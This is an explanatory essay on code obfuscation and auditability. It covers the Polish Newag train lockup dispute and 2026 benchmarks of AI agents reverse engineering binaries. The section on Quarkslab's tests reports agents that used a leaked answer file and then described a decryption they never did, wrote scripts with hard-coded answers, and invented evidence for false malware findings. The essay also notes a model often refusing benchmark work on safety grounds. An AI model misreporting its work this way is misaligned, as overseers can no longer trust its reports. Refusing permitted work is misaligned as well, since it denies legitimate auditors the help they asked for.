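# AI-driven code obfuscation and the auditability that oversight requires

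## Who needs to read a program, and who should be kept from reading it?

Code obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing how it behaves. Companies use it to protect their designs from copying, armed forces use it to protect weapons that an enemy may capture, and malware authors use it to get past antivirus software. It can also hide a backdoor, a function that someone adds deliberately to gain access or control without the system owner's consent. Language models can easily write obfuscated code, and they can also read code that used to be unreadable.

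Auditability is the degree to which an outside examiner, with a given amount of access, time and tools, can establish what a system does. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage.

### From source code to binary

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C, with names and comments that help other people follow it. A processor cannot run this text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. The compiler discards the comments, usually discards the names, and often rearranges the logic to make the program faster. Many companies ship only the binary, so customers can run the program but cannot easily read it.

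Reverse engineering means working out what a program or chip does from the finished product, without its source or design files. For software, the usual tool is a decompiler, which turns a binary back into something resembling source code. In the output, the names are arbitrary, some values have the wrong type (a number instead of text, for example), and the logic may differ from the original because the compiler rearranged it. A binary is therefore hard to read even before anyone obfuscates it, though a patient analyst can still learn a lot from the decompiled code.

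The techniques fall into a few families:

- Renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless or misleading ones.
- Data obfuscation changes how a program stores its values, so that a reader does not recognise them.
- Control-flow obfuscation makes the order of the program's steps hard to follow.
- Structural obfuscation redraws the boundaries between the program's parts.
- Packing encodes or encrypts the whole file, which then unpacks itself when it runs.
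- Cryptographic obfuscation aims to make understanding a program as hard as breaking a cipher.

Apart from the cryptographic kind, these methods buy time. They make reverse engineering slower and more expensive, and a determined reader may still succeed.

### Why anyone would do this honestly

Much obfuscation is legitimate, and the most common reason for it is to protect a trade secret. A firm that has spent years developing engine-control software has to put a copy in every engine it sells, including the ones its competitors buy. Copyright stops competitors from copying the program but does little to stop them or anyone else from learning the idea behind it.

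Licence enforcement is another reason to keep people from reading a program. A program may check whether the customer has paid, and the check does little good if the customer can find and remove it. Tamper resistance is a similar reason, since a bank does not want thieves modifying its app and a game company does not want players changing the game's rules.

Obfuscation causes problems even when everyone is honest. It complicates the build and makes faults harder to trace. Once a company stops maintaining a program, whoever still depends on it has to maintain code that the company made hard to understand.

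At least six parties may have a reason to read a given program, or to stop others from reading it. The author knows it best. The owner, often a different company, operates the system and is responsible for it. Users depend on it but will almost never read it. A regulator may need to check it before approval or after an accident. A competitor would like to learn from it, and an attacker is looking for a weakness.

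Obfuscation works equally well against a thief and a safety inspector if both hold only the obfuscated copy. Most of the argument is therefore about who gets a readable copy and on what terms. This is harder to settle because the same party often has more than one role.

### The trains that would not start

Newag is a train manufacturer in Nowy Sącz, southern Poland. Its Impuls trains are electric multiple units, passenger trains that need no separate locomotive, and several Polish regions run them. In 2017 the company delivered eleven to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional operator in Lower Silesia. In June 2021 the operator invited bids for a major overhaul of all eleven.

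Three companies bid: Newag itself, the repair works ZNTK Mińsk Mazowiecki, and an independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski. SPS won, signed a contract that September, and had 60 working days to overhaul a train. These details come from Newag's white book *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025), in which Newag also says that price was the operator's only criterion.

During the overhauls, according to the rail news site RAILTARGET, two trains were already stuck in the workshop when SPS received another that was still running. SPS wanted to use it to tow one of the stuck trains out of the way, but once workers coupled the two together, the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls stopped in very similar circumstances at a different workshop, in Szczecin. With more than half of these trains out of service, the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements.

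SPS found no sign of an error, and the contract penalties eventually reached 2 million złoty (about €462,000), according to the news site Notes from Poland. The operator concluded that SPS lacked the know-how for modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and got them working. According to RAILTARGET, Newag said at the time that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, though the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

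SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out what the software was doing. They had no source code, so they worked from the binaries. They reported code that stopped a train from running under certain conditions, several of which had little to do with its mechanical state. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* described one condition as ten days at the GPS coordinates of a competitor's workshop. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* described another as the replacement of certain parts without a serial number that the manufacturer had approved.

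The failures were not limited to one workshop. The Polish news site Onet broke the story in December 2023. According to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*, Onet found trains that would not start after maintenance by outside firms, after a million kilometres or, in several cases, after 21 November 2022 for no visible reason. Janusz Cieszyński, a former digitalisation minister, confirmed the findings.

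Three of the researchers explained their work at a hacker conference in Germany that same month. In 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*, they describe several "lockup mechanisms" that cut a train's power or disabled its compressors, and say they are "100% certain" of what they found.

### What Newag answers

Newag denies all the allegations and says it never introduced anything meant to make trains fail or keep competitors from servicing them. It also says it had no motive, because maintenance is about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation for reliability that sells new trains. When a journalist asked how the locking code had got into the software, Newag's spokesperson, Łukasz Mikołajczyk, questioned whether the code existed.

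Newag also argues that SPS took on work for which it had neither the software nor the skills, and that it had earlier fitted wheels and brake discs that did not match the trains' technical documentation. Newag says the operator, Koleje Dolnośląskie, never bought the control software or a licence to use it, so it had no licence to pass on to a workshop. Newag reads Polish and EU law as allowing only a lawful holder of a program to decompile it, and says that the operator, the workshop and the hackers did not qualify. It also argues that publishing the method endangers passengers, since other manufacturers use the same controllers.

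The licensing point is serious whatever the binaries contain. By Newag's account, Poland's rail regulator had repeatedly told operators to settle software access in their purchase contracts, and this operator ran its trains for years without doing so. The argument from motive is weaker, because Newag had bid for this overhaul and so did have something to gain when the winner failed. An argument about motive also cannot establish what a binary contains when other people can examine it.

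Tampering by the hackers also cannot explain the original stoppages. According to Newag's own calendar, both the operator and SPS were asking the company in April 2022 for help with trains that would not start. Newag first reported suspected interference to the authorities that June. Incompetence at SPS could still explain what happened there, but it is a weaker explanation for a similar stop in Szczecin.

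Another question is whether the repaired trains are safe. Newag demanded that operators withdraw them, claiming that someone had "hacked" them. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* says the company could not substantiate this claim. Dragon Sector replied, in a statement that Railway Technology published in translation, that it had not changed the controllers' code and that every train still ran the original software. Newag's white book accuses the hackers of swapping computers between trains, breaking technical protections and decompiling code. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a copy of a program can be read without altering the program. Comparing the binary in each controller with the one Newag delivered would show whether anyone had changed it.

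That comparison would not show who wrote the locking code. Any competent analyst with the same binaries can check whether the conditions are there, which is the greatest strength of Dragon Sector's position. Tracing those conditions to a person or a decision requires development records, which an outside analyst does not have.

### The proceedings

Newag says that Poland's competition office, UOKiK, declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered SPS's complaint a civil matter. Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare* reported that UOKiK did investigate after the story broke. Newag reported the hackers to the police and security services, and in October 2023 the Internal Security Agency passed a notice of a suspected crime to prosecutors in Nowy Sącz. On 26 March 2024, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing another region's contract with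 Newag, West Pomerania's order for 17 trains. The bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* gives possible "technical solutions" by Newag as the subject of the audit.

In *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, Krechetov and Savenkova reported in July 2024 that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in the Warsaw District Court for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million for damage to its reputation. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains.

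By 2025 there were two suits, and they named individual members of Dragon Sector as well as the workshop. Techdirt put the sums at $1.7 million in one court, for copyright violations and unlawful competition, and $1.36 million in the other. Both were still pending in the 2025 coverage. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* added that three more trains had recently locked up, and that Newag had first refused to unlock them and then relented. (iFixit sells repair parts and campaigns for a right to repair, so it is hardly neutral here.)

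The case is hard partly because SPS had two roles. It was working for the trains' owner, which had good reason to ask why they had stopped, but it was also a competitor that had just beaten Newag to a contract. A rule that allowed owners but not competitors to read the code would not have settled whether SPS could read it.

Newag's proposed remedy relies mainly on keeping people out. In March 2023 the company recommended to the military counterintelligence service and the rail regulator that owners block any interference with a train's safety systems, verify the integrity of the control software once, and then seal the key service and diagnostic connectors. Seals would make tampering harder, but they would also make it harder for the next owner whose train stops working to find out why. An integrity check usually compares software with the version the maker supplied, so it can catch later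 changes but not anything already in that version.

### Secret, obfuscated, or too complex

People call code unreadable for at least three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

Code can be secret, meaning that a readable version exists but the person who needs it does not have it. The Impuls software was secret because Koleje Dolnośląskie had neither the source nor a licence, and the dispute since then has been about access. Secret code may be tidy. The remedy is to hand over the readable version through a contract, a court order or source escrow, in which the author deposits the source with a trusted third party who releases it under agreed conditions.

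Obfuscated code is deliberately hard to follow, but it need not be secret. Many websites send it to every visitor's browser. The GNU Project, which publishes one of the main open-source licences, does not count obfuscated source as source code. The author often has a clean original and could hand it over, but an auditor would then have to confirm that it does the same thing as the version in use.

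Code can also be fully published, with nothing hidden, and still be too complex for a competent reader to understand in reasonable time. Disclosure rules achieve little in this case because no clearer version exists to disclose. Someone has to rewrite the program or find evidence about its behaviour that does not depend on reading it.

An auditor often cannot tell whether hard-to-read code was written that way on purpose. This helps anyone who has planted a backdoor, because they can plausibly claim the code is just messy.

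## Does AI do more for those who hide code or for those who read it?

Reverse engineering a binary has usually taken a specialist a long time. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent here is a language model that runs a decompiler and other tools, looks at the output and decides what to try next.

The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that AI helps those who read code more than those who hide it. How much more depends on how many programs there are to read and whether anyone can check what the AI agent reports.

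### A test on programs no model had seen

Measuring how well an agent reads binaries is hard. Models train on huge amounts of public code, so an agent may recognise a program rather than work out what it does. Researchers can avoid this by writing new, small puzzles, but an agent's results on those are a poor guide to how well it would read commercial software.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, dealt with both problems by writing full-sized programs from scratch and keeping them private. Their benchmark, SRE-Bench, took experts more than 5,000 hours. It has 19 programs, averaging about 16,900 lines of code, which the researchers compiled with various settings and in about half the cases wrapped in protections of their own design. That gave them 262 binaries. Each comes with six tasks that software can mark automatically, 1,572 in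 all. (Some of the co-authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the benchmark ranks.)

The tasks differ by type of program. For a file compressor, the agent gets only the half that compresses files and must write the half that decompresses them. For a network program, it must write a client that can communicate with the server. The malware is a harmless imitation, and the agent must write a clean-up tool that removes everything the malware planted without damaging the user's own files. The firmware, which is software built into a device, runs on a fictional locked chip that the agent must take control of. In each game, the agent must work out how to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play and are not mentioned in the manual. Of the five tasks, this is the closest to the problem an auditor faces with a backdoor.

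OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model when the benchmark came out in August 2026. According to *SRE-Bench*, the project page of DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that created the test, the model earned 61.4% of the available points per binary but completed all six tasks for only 31.5% of the binaries.

The public leaderboard for Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) shows that Sol fully solved 66% of the network binaries and 44% of the compressors, but only 8% of the malware and none of the games. In the games, it still triggered an average of about 3.5 of the six hidden behaviours. That is impressive reverse engineering, but an audit that finds four of six hidden functions fails if one of the other two is the backdoor.

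### Why the same model has two scores

Sol's successor, Astra, did far better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 88.0% on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. It also reports 55.9% for Sol, which scored 31.5% in the benchmark's first results.

Both of Sol's figures count fully solved binaries. (OpenAI calls these "tasks", although each binary has six tasks.) The figures differ because the researchers ran the model in two different set-ups. In the standard one, every model used the same simple agent software, with safeguards against hacking switched on and a limit of 500 steps or six hours per run. For the higher figures, the models used their developers' own agent software, with no such safeguards and no limit on the budget. In that set-up, Sol solved 5.8% of binaries at the medium reasoning setting and 55.8% at the maximum, which is trivially different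 from OpenAI's 55.9%.

| Model | Fully solved, standard set-up | Fully solved, developer's set-up, one attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% (of 181 graded) | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% (of 254 graded) | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% (of 223 graded) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% (of 256 graded) | – | – |

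OpenAI's announcement also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, next to Astra's 88.0%. The 12.5% matches Opus 5's score in the standard set-up, so the two numbers are not comparable. The newer Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's own software, came within six points of Astra.

Astra's 82.3% in the standard set-up covers only the 181 of its 262 runs that produced something to grade. The rest produced nothing, largely because the model often refused the work on safety grounds. Astra solved 57% of all 262 binaries. The ungraded runs include every game and all the firmware, so 82.3% and 31.5% describe different sets of programs. The fairest comparison between the two models is 88.0% against 55.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

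The 99.2% figure is the one most likely to mislead an auditor, because it counts a success whenever at least one of four attempts was right. The researchers had a private grader to identify the correct attempts. For 69 of the binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions. Someone using Astra on an unfamiliar train controller would get four answers and have no grader to check them. Spence and colleagues acknowledge this and treat choosing the right answer as an open problem.

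### What protection still costs the reader

SRE-Bench also measures how much obfuscation helps those who hide code. Its protection suite has 44 mechanisms in more than 27,000 lines of code, and more than half of them have no public implementation that a model could have studied. The researchers compared protected binaries with unprotected ones compiled in the same way.

Protection sharply lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.33 out of 6 on the unprotected binaries, second only to Astra, but 0.32 on the protected ones. Sol fell from 4.69 to 2.50, while Astra lost only a tenth of a point. Astra's cost per point was 1.5 times as high on protected binaries as on unprotected ones. The ratio was 3.4 for Sol and ranged from 9 to 35 for the weaker models.

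Two models can perform almost equally well on ordinary code but very differently on obfuscated code. An auditor who tests an AI tool only on ordinary code therefore learns very little about how it will perform on obfuscated code.

The four weakest models lost between 50% and 71% of their score when a binary no longer contained the programmers' function names. DAPLab had suggested, from the results of the first five models, that agents match patterns more than they reason about what code means. That fits the weaker models well but not Astra, whose score was the same with or without names.

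Familiarity with the program also makes a large difference. Two OpenAI models each solved all eight versions of a well-known public compression program with about 200 lines changed, taking about ten minutes and two or three dollars each time. On the benchmark's own full-sized compressor, Sol solved seven of eight versions at about $31 each, and the older GPT-5.5 solved three. Size mattered too, since both models had no trouble with a private compressor of only 1,100 lines.

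Commercial programs usually contain a lot of open-source code, which an agent should get through quickly. It has no such advantage with code the company wrote itself, where a deliberately hidden function is more likely to be. Many real systems also run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, far more than anything in SRE-Bench. The benchmark therefore does not show whether Astra could read a whole signalling system or an aircraft's flight software.

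Other academic benchmarks from 2026 resemble that kind of work even less. According to Spence and colleagues, CREBench's 432 challenges about cryptographic code come from 48 programs averaging 526 lines, and 39 of the 48 are slight modifications of open-source projects. The programs in AgentRE-Bench average 64 lines and those in CrackMeBench 36. A high score on any of these benchmarks would be weak evidence of how well an AI would perform in an audit.

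### An earlier test, with prices

*The Cost of Understanding* describes a smaller experiment that Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, ran in April 2026. The team used an academic obfuscator to disguise one short password-checking program in 21 different ways. It then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password from each version without running the program. Two versions hung, which left 19 obfuscated versions and an unobfuscated control.

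The model solved eight of these 20 targets, including the control. It solved four of the six with a single protection, three of the six with two, and none of the seven with the heaviest mixes.

The team reran the test with six of the beaten protections at their most aggressive settings, and the model still beat all six. In the worst case, the time rose from 8 minutes to 35 and the cost from $1.47 to $6.60.

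Elastic reports average costs of $2.39 per success and $4.83 per failure, though the itemised costs of the eight successes average about $2.03, so the first figure looks slightly too high. Nobody knows in advance which binaries an agent will solve, so the cost of reading has to include the failures. With them included, each solved binary cost roughly $9.

These results reflect cheap, unattended analysis more than the model's best performance. A second copy of the model supervised the work and stopped any attempt that seemed stuck. The Elastic researchers think Opus 4.6 might have solved some of the harder targets with more money and a little guidance. Their interest was practical because they run automated pipelines that process large numbers of suspicious files. A program that costs $6 and takes half an hour to read may be too expensive and slow for those pipelines.

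This evidence also comes from one tiny program and one model, Opus 4.6, which later models have overtaken. The newer Opus 5 solved only an eighth of the SRE-Bench binaries in the standard set-up.

### Right answers without the reading

A customer of Quarkslab, a French security company that develops software protections, claimed that AI had made obfuscation obsolete. With that claim in mind, Quarkslab ran tests over a couple of weeks and published the results in August 2026. Its researchers hid strings (short pieces of text) in a series of increasingly protected binaries. They gave each binary to an agent running mostly on Opus 4.6, and in later sessions on Opus 5, and asked it to recover the strings and provide a script that would do the same.

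The agents often succeeded. At the time of the tests, recovering strings from protected code took about 45 minutes on average. The agents looked for the small part of the program that produced the answer and dealt only with that part, rather than undoing the obfuscation. "We never caught it defeating a protection", the company writes.

Quarkslab concludes that AI has not broken obfuscation, because nothing was deobfuscated. This seems to overrate obfuscation. If a firm obfuscates its software to hide a secret and an attacker finds it, the protection has failed, even if the attacker never understands the rest of the code. Quarkslab's more modest claim, that obfuscation multiplies an attacker's costs, is easier to accept.

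A thief needs only one secret from a program and can get it by going around the protection, but an auditor who has to establish that the program contains nothing harmful cannot leave most of it unread. Agents that always take the easiest route to an answer are therefore better suited to theft than to inspection, at least when they work unsupervised.

The agents' reports were a worse problem. In one session, the researchers had accidentally left a file with the correct strings in the agent's workspace. The agent found it, returned the strings, and wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never done. In several other sessions, agents wrote scripts that they described at the top as emulating the program (running it on simulated hardware), but the scripts only printed the answer. In at least one of those cases, the agent had worked out the answer from the binary by another method that the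 script did not show. In other cases, the script contained a prewritten answer to fall back on, sometimes taken from an earlier, similar puzzle.

None of this was visible from the tone. Quarkslab found the reports equally confident whether the agent had done the work or invented it.

The agents also wrongly reported malicious code. Some of the test binaries contained Quarkslab's own protective code, which checks for tampering. Agents repeatedly described this code as spyware or as malware that takes orders from a remote server. Once an agent had reached that conclusion, it kept to it for the rest of the analysis, occasionally with made-up evidence. Anyone using an agent to look for backdoors should expect some false reports like these. In a dispute like the one over the Polish trains, a confident but wrong report of a hidden function could do a lot of damage before anyone checked it.

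Quarkslab calls its experiment exploratory and gives no overall success rate, so the experiment shows that these failures happen but not how often. Some independent support comes from Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues at the company Ricerca Security, who studied three AI agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking contests. In the logs of failed attempts, they identified four weaknesses. Two of these, trusting observations too much and sticking to a plan after it had stopped making sense, closely match Quarkslab's account. The other two were habits carried over from training and the limited amount of text a model can keep in view.

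SRE-Bench is less exposed to these problems because it grades working software instead of reports. An agent has to produce, for example, a client that the server accepts or a clean-up tool that works. The researchers also had agents look for shortcuts in early versions of the test. One agent found a hidden behaviour by searching for its name, which was still in the binary as readable text, and the researchers then removed this shortcut.

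An audit could adopt the same standard for positive findings. If an agent reports a hidden function, it should be able to give the conditions that trigger it, as Dragon Sector did for the trains, so that a second analyst can try them out. The method does nothing for a report that an agent found no hidden function, because there is nothing to trigger. The SRE-Bench games do not test that case either, as the agents knew there was something to find. (How often reviewers catch a planted backdoor without that knowledge is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

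### Reading malware outside the laboratory

Analysts do not always need AI to read obfuscated code. *Breaking the Seal* (hasherezade, 2026) examines JSCeal, a program that steals cryptocurrency and passwords and is protected by several kinds of obfuscation. Researchers at the security company Check Point built conventional tools that undo this protection without running the malware. They use a language model only in an optional last step, to suggest meaningful names that make the recovered code easier to navigate.

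This arrangement suits audits well because conventional tools do the part where an invented result would be dangerous, while the model does a part where mistakes are annoying but easy to correct. However, someone has to build tools for the particular protection used.

AI can also spot malware that other products miss. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes how Ire, the company's AI system for analysing malware, linked a file to a known malware family. On 28 May 2026, one of 72 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of such products, flagged the file as malicious. A week later, seven of 70 did. Microsoft chose to publicise this single case, so it shows that such a system can detect malware before most antivirus products do, but not how often it does so or how many harmless files it flags.

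### AI on the side of concealment

Writing protective code used to require scarce skills, but AI has made it easier. In the same project that tested Opus 4.6 as a reader, the Elastic researchers had one week and used the model to write new protections aimed specifically at AI analysis. These worked nearly as well against Opus 4.6 as the heaviest settings of the academic obfuscator. Elastic Security Labs concludes that such defences are quick and inexpensive to develop.

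That is a real gain for whoever wants to hide something, but the evidence for it is narrow. The new protections had to stop one model, which was not allowed to run the program, from solving one small puzzle. SRE-Bench is a reminder of how quickly this kind of advantage can disappear. Experts with six years' experience on average built its protection suite, it stopped nearly every model available in August 2026, and it barely affected Astra's score. The suite was not designed specifically to confuse AI, however, and a future one might be. It remains uncertain how Astra would cope with protections that an equally capable model had written to defeat it. (Mathematics sets some limits on what obfuscation can achieve against any reader, however capable.)

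The best-documented case outside the laboratory is Blind LLM Agents, a tool meant to stop language models from analysing commercial software and reproducing its features. Its developer, Timo Zhang, released it at the end of October 2026. Zhang pointed out that coding agents can reverse engineer published software packages within minutes, and that traditional obfuscation was not designed with them in mind.

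Other people soon began using the tool to hide malicious code. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026) ("A tool meant to counter AI reverse engineering is being used to hide malicious code"), a report in the Chinese trade press, describes a search of VirusTotal by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. The search found 210 files from between 31 October and 17 November that matched the tool's characteristics. At least five antivirus products had flagged 32 of them as malicious. Two looked like test versions of a banking trojan, malware that steals from people's bank accounts. They posed as a SentinelOne product and had a lot in common with Kremlin, a Brazilian banking toolkit that Elastic had discovered earlier. SentinelLABS judged them to be probable variants of it.

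Not all of the 210 files are malware. Most drew few antivirus warnings or none, and some may well be the commercial software that the tool was meant for. Still, it took under three weeks for a tool with a legitimate purpose to be found protecting probable malware.

The obfuscation did not protect the malware very well. SentinelLABS told the agents in its own AI analysis system what to expect from the tool, then gave them one of the two files. The agents recovered the file's core behaviour without running it. The researchers then tried two sample files that Zhang had published as benchmarks. They briefed only one of two groups of agents about the tool and gave both the same spending limit. Both groups worked out the main findings, but the uninformed agents used up their budget before finishing the report.

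Ordinary antivirus software did not have much trouble either. Nineteen products flagged each of the two suspected trojans. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* says the tool slows analysis without stopping it, and adds that its traps can help defenders recognise files that use it. Widely available protections generally have this weakness, because their distinctive features make them easy to spot. SentinelOne sells malware protection and has an interest in this conclusion. The comparison also rests on very few files, all from the tool's first weeks.

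### One program or a million

Some of these results seem to contradict each other. Elastic found that layers of obfuscation defeated the model reading the code, while SRE-Bench found that they made almost no difference to Astra. The models' release dates explain much of this. The results that most favor concealment come from older models (Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and those in the first SRE-Bench ranking), and the results from the newer Opus 5.5 and Astra favor it less.

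Better test conditions explain part of the apparent jump. Sol scored 24 points higher in its developer's set-up than in the standard one. But Opus 5 in the standard set-up and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's are 70 points apart, and test conditions are unlikely to account for all of that difference.

Reading code with AI has become cheaper as well as more effective. In the standard set-up, Astra averaged $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary with a gradable answer, while Sol averaged $42.50 and 88 minutes and solved far fewer. GLM-5.2, the weakest of the eight models in that set-up, also cost more than Astra, at $26.60 per binary, and did not fully solve any. Vals AI found that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected binaries that the agent never cracked.

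Whether $13.50 per program is affordable depends on how many programs must be read. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. Reading them all at Astra's price would cost nearly $10 million a day, which no antivirus company could sustain. These companies have to filter out most files by cheaper means, so obfuscation still helps malware authors even if it makes each file only slightly more expensive to read. Malware authors can apply ready-made protection to any number of files for almost nothing. At this scale, those who hide code have the advantage, and AI has probably increased it.

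The owner of a safety-critical system is in a much better position. A rail operator has only a handful of software versions to examine, and an extra $10 or even $10,000 for each would be trivial compared with the penalties that the stopped trains cost SPS. The operator can run the agent many times, use several different models, and pay a human analyst to check whatever they find. Obfuscation that raises the cost of reading by half is hardly an obstacle for such an owner. Most of the time and money will go to checking the results, especially a report that the software is clean.

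Cheap code reading can also hurt software owners, because a competitor can use the same $13.50 reader to look for trade secrets in a manufacturer's code. The competitor needs only the part worth copying, not a complete or even honest account of the code, and can fairly easily test whether what it took works. A safety inspector has to account for the whole program and usually has no such test, so the fall in price has so far helped copiers more than inspectors.

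## What has been proved about hiding how a program works?

Protections that defeat one AI model may not defeat the next, as Astra's results on SRE-Bench showed. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares everyday obfuscation to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, because people regularly break both. Cryptographers want a guarantee that holds against any reader with a realistic amount of computing time, including future AI models.

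Researchers have proved that the most ambitious guarantee is impossible. A weaker one is possible if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, but it still takes too much computation to apply to a real program.

### Revealing nothing but the outputs

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing that a reader could not learn by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. The obfuscated program must also behave like the original and must not be vastly larger or slower.

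Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can hide the workings of every program. The proof in the journal version, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012), uses the fact that someone who has a program's code can give that code to another program as input, while someone who can only query the program cannot.

Two programs can share two long random secrets, a password and a reply. The first program outputs the reply if given the password and zeros otherwise. The second takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if that program returns the reply.

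Someone who can only query these programs would have to guess one of the secrets to tell the first program from one that always outputs zeros, which is practically impossible. Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can tell them apart by feeding each to the second program. The output is 1 for the first program and almost certainly 0 for the one that always outputs zeros.

Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one and extend the argument to circuits, which are programs written as a fixed network of logic gates. For this step they assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If an efficient obfuscator of this kind existed, one-way functions would exist too, so such an obfuscator is impossible whether or not the assumption is true.

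The result still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited time, or if it has to hide only a single yes-or-no fact. For the programs in the proof, a reader can quickly recover the entire original source from any program that does the same thing.

The theorem has limited consequences for ordinary software. Its counterexample is "somewhat contrived", as its inventors admit, and it may still be possible to hide how a particular engine controller works. The theorem also doesn't give auditors a technique for reading a controller whose code has been obfuscated. But it does mean that no product can guarantee, for whatever program a customer supplies, that the obfuscated code reveals nothing beyond the program's inputs and outputs.

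### Hiding which version it is

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker guarantee. If someone obfuscates one of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function, such as two methods of sorting a list, no efficient algorithm can determine from the result which program it was.

iO hides secrets as well as any general method can, although its definition seems weak because it does not name any secret that iO must hide. If an engineer could rewrite a program so that its code no longer gave away a trade secret, applying iO to the original would protect the secret just as well. This is because nobody can tell the obfuscated original from the obfuscated rewrite, provided the original is first padded to the same size as the rewrite. But if every program that does the job gives the secret away, iO cannot hide it.

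The definition does not directly cover backdoors. A program with a backdoor and a clean one behave differently on the trigger input, so they compute different functions, and iO alone does not guarantee that their obfuscated versions will look alike. Hiding the difference requires additional cryptography.

For over a decade, nobody knew how to build iO for general programs. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues implemented it in *Idea: Benchmarking Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2015) and found it far from practical. Its security was also in doubt because it relied on new mathematical tools that had received little scrutiny.

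Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, put the idea on much firmer ground. They proved that iO exists for all circuits of reasonable size if four problems are hard:

- a problem about pairs of algebraic groups, of the kind that elliptic curves provide (SXDH);
- solving linear equations when every equation contains a small error (learning with errors, or LWE);
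- solving linear equations when a small fraction of them are wrong (learning parity with noise, or LPN);
- predicting the output of a very simple random-number generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

The four problems have to be hard even for attackers with considerably more time than cryptographers usually allow. Most cryptographers find this plausible, but nobody has proved it for any of them. A large quantum computer would solve the first. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the field's main open question is whether iO can withstand attacks by quantum computers. The candidates that might do so use lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

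AI may speed up that process. Anthropic has found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles that cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers (Ben-Sasson, 2026, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). Whether the algorithm affects any of the assumptions behind iO is a separate question. If someone broke one of those assumptions, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer protect any code.

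### What it costs in 2026

Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) says the best-founded iO methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method, Diamond iO, is far faster but relies on less tested assumptions about lattices. It is still infeasible, but Buterin thinks a few more optimisations might make it usable for some purposes. The Ethereum Foundation employs one of Diamond iO's developers, so Buterin has no obvious reason to understate how practical it is.

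In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) speed up the step that turns functional encryption, a related cryptographic tool, into iO by replacing repeated rounds of encryption with simple matrix products. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. The rest of the process is still far too slow, and they write that iO "remains far from practical".

Early implementations handle only toy programs. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, which interviewed the developers. If "4-bit" refers to the input, the circuit has only 16 possible inputs, and anyone could learn everything it does by trying them all. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter. It listed the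 work as 10% complete while the first quarter's task was still in progress.

Another line of research, local mixing, does not rely on security proofs based on well-known hard problems. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls it a "wild and risky bet". Other kinds of cryptography became trustworthy through decades of attack and repair, and the developers of local mixing hope that AI can compress that process into a few years.

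The computing resources that methods in this field need can fall suddenly. Witness encryption, which is related to iO, locks a message so that only someone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, reduced the size of an encrypted message to 7.88 GiB, and a laptop can produce one in seconds. A method from earlier the same year would have needed more than 100 billion GiB. This does not make iO practical, because witness encryption hides a message and not a program, but an auditor should not count on iO remaining impractical.

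### What no checker can do

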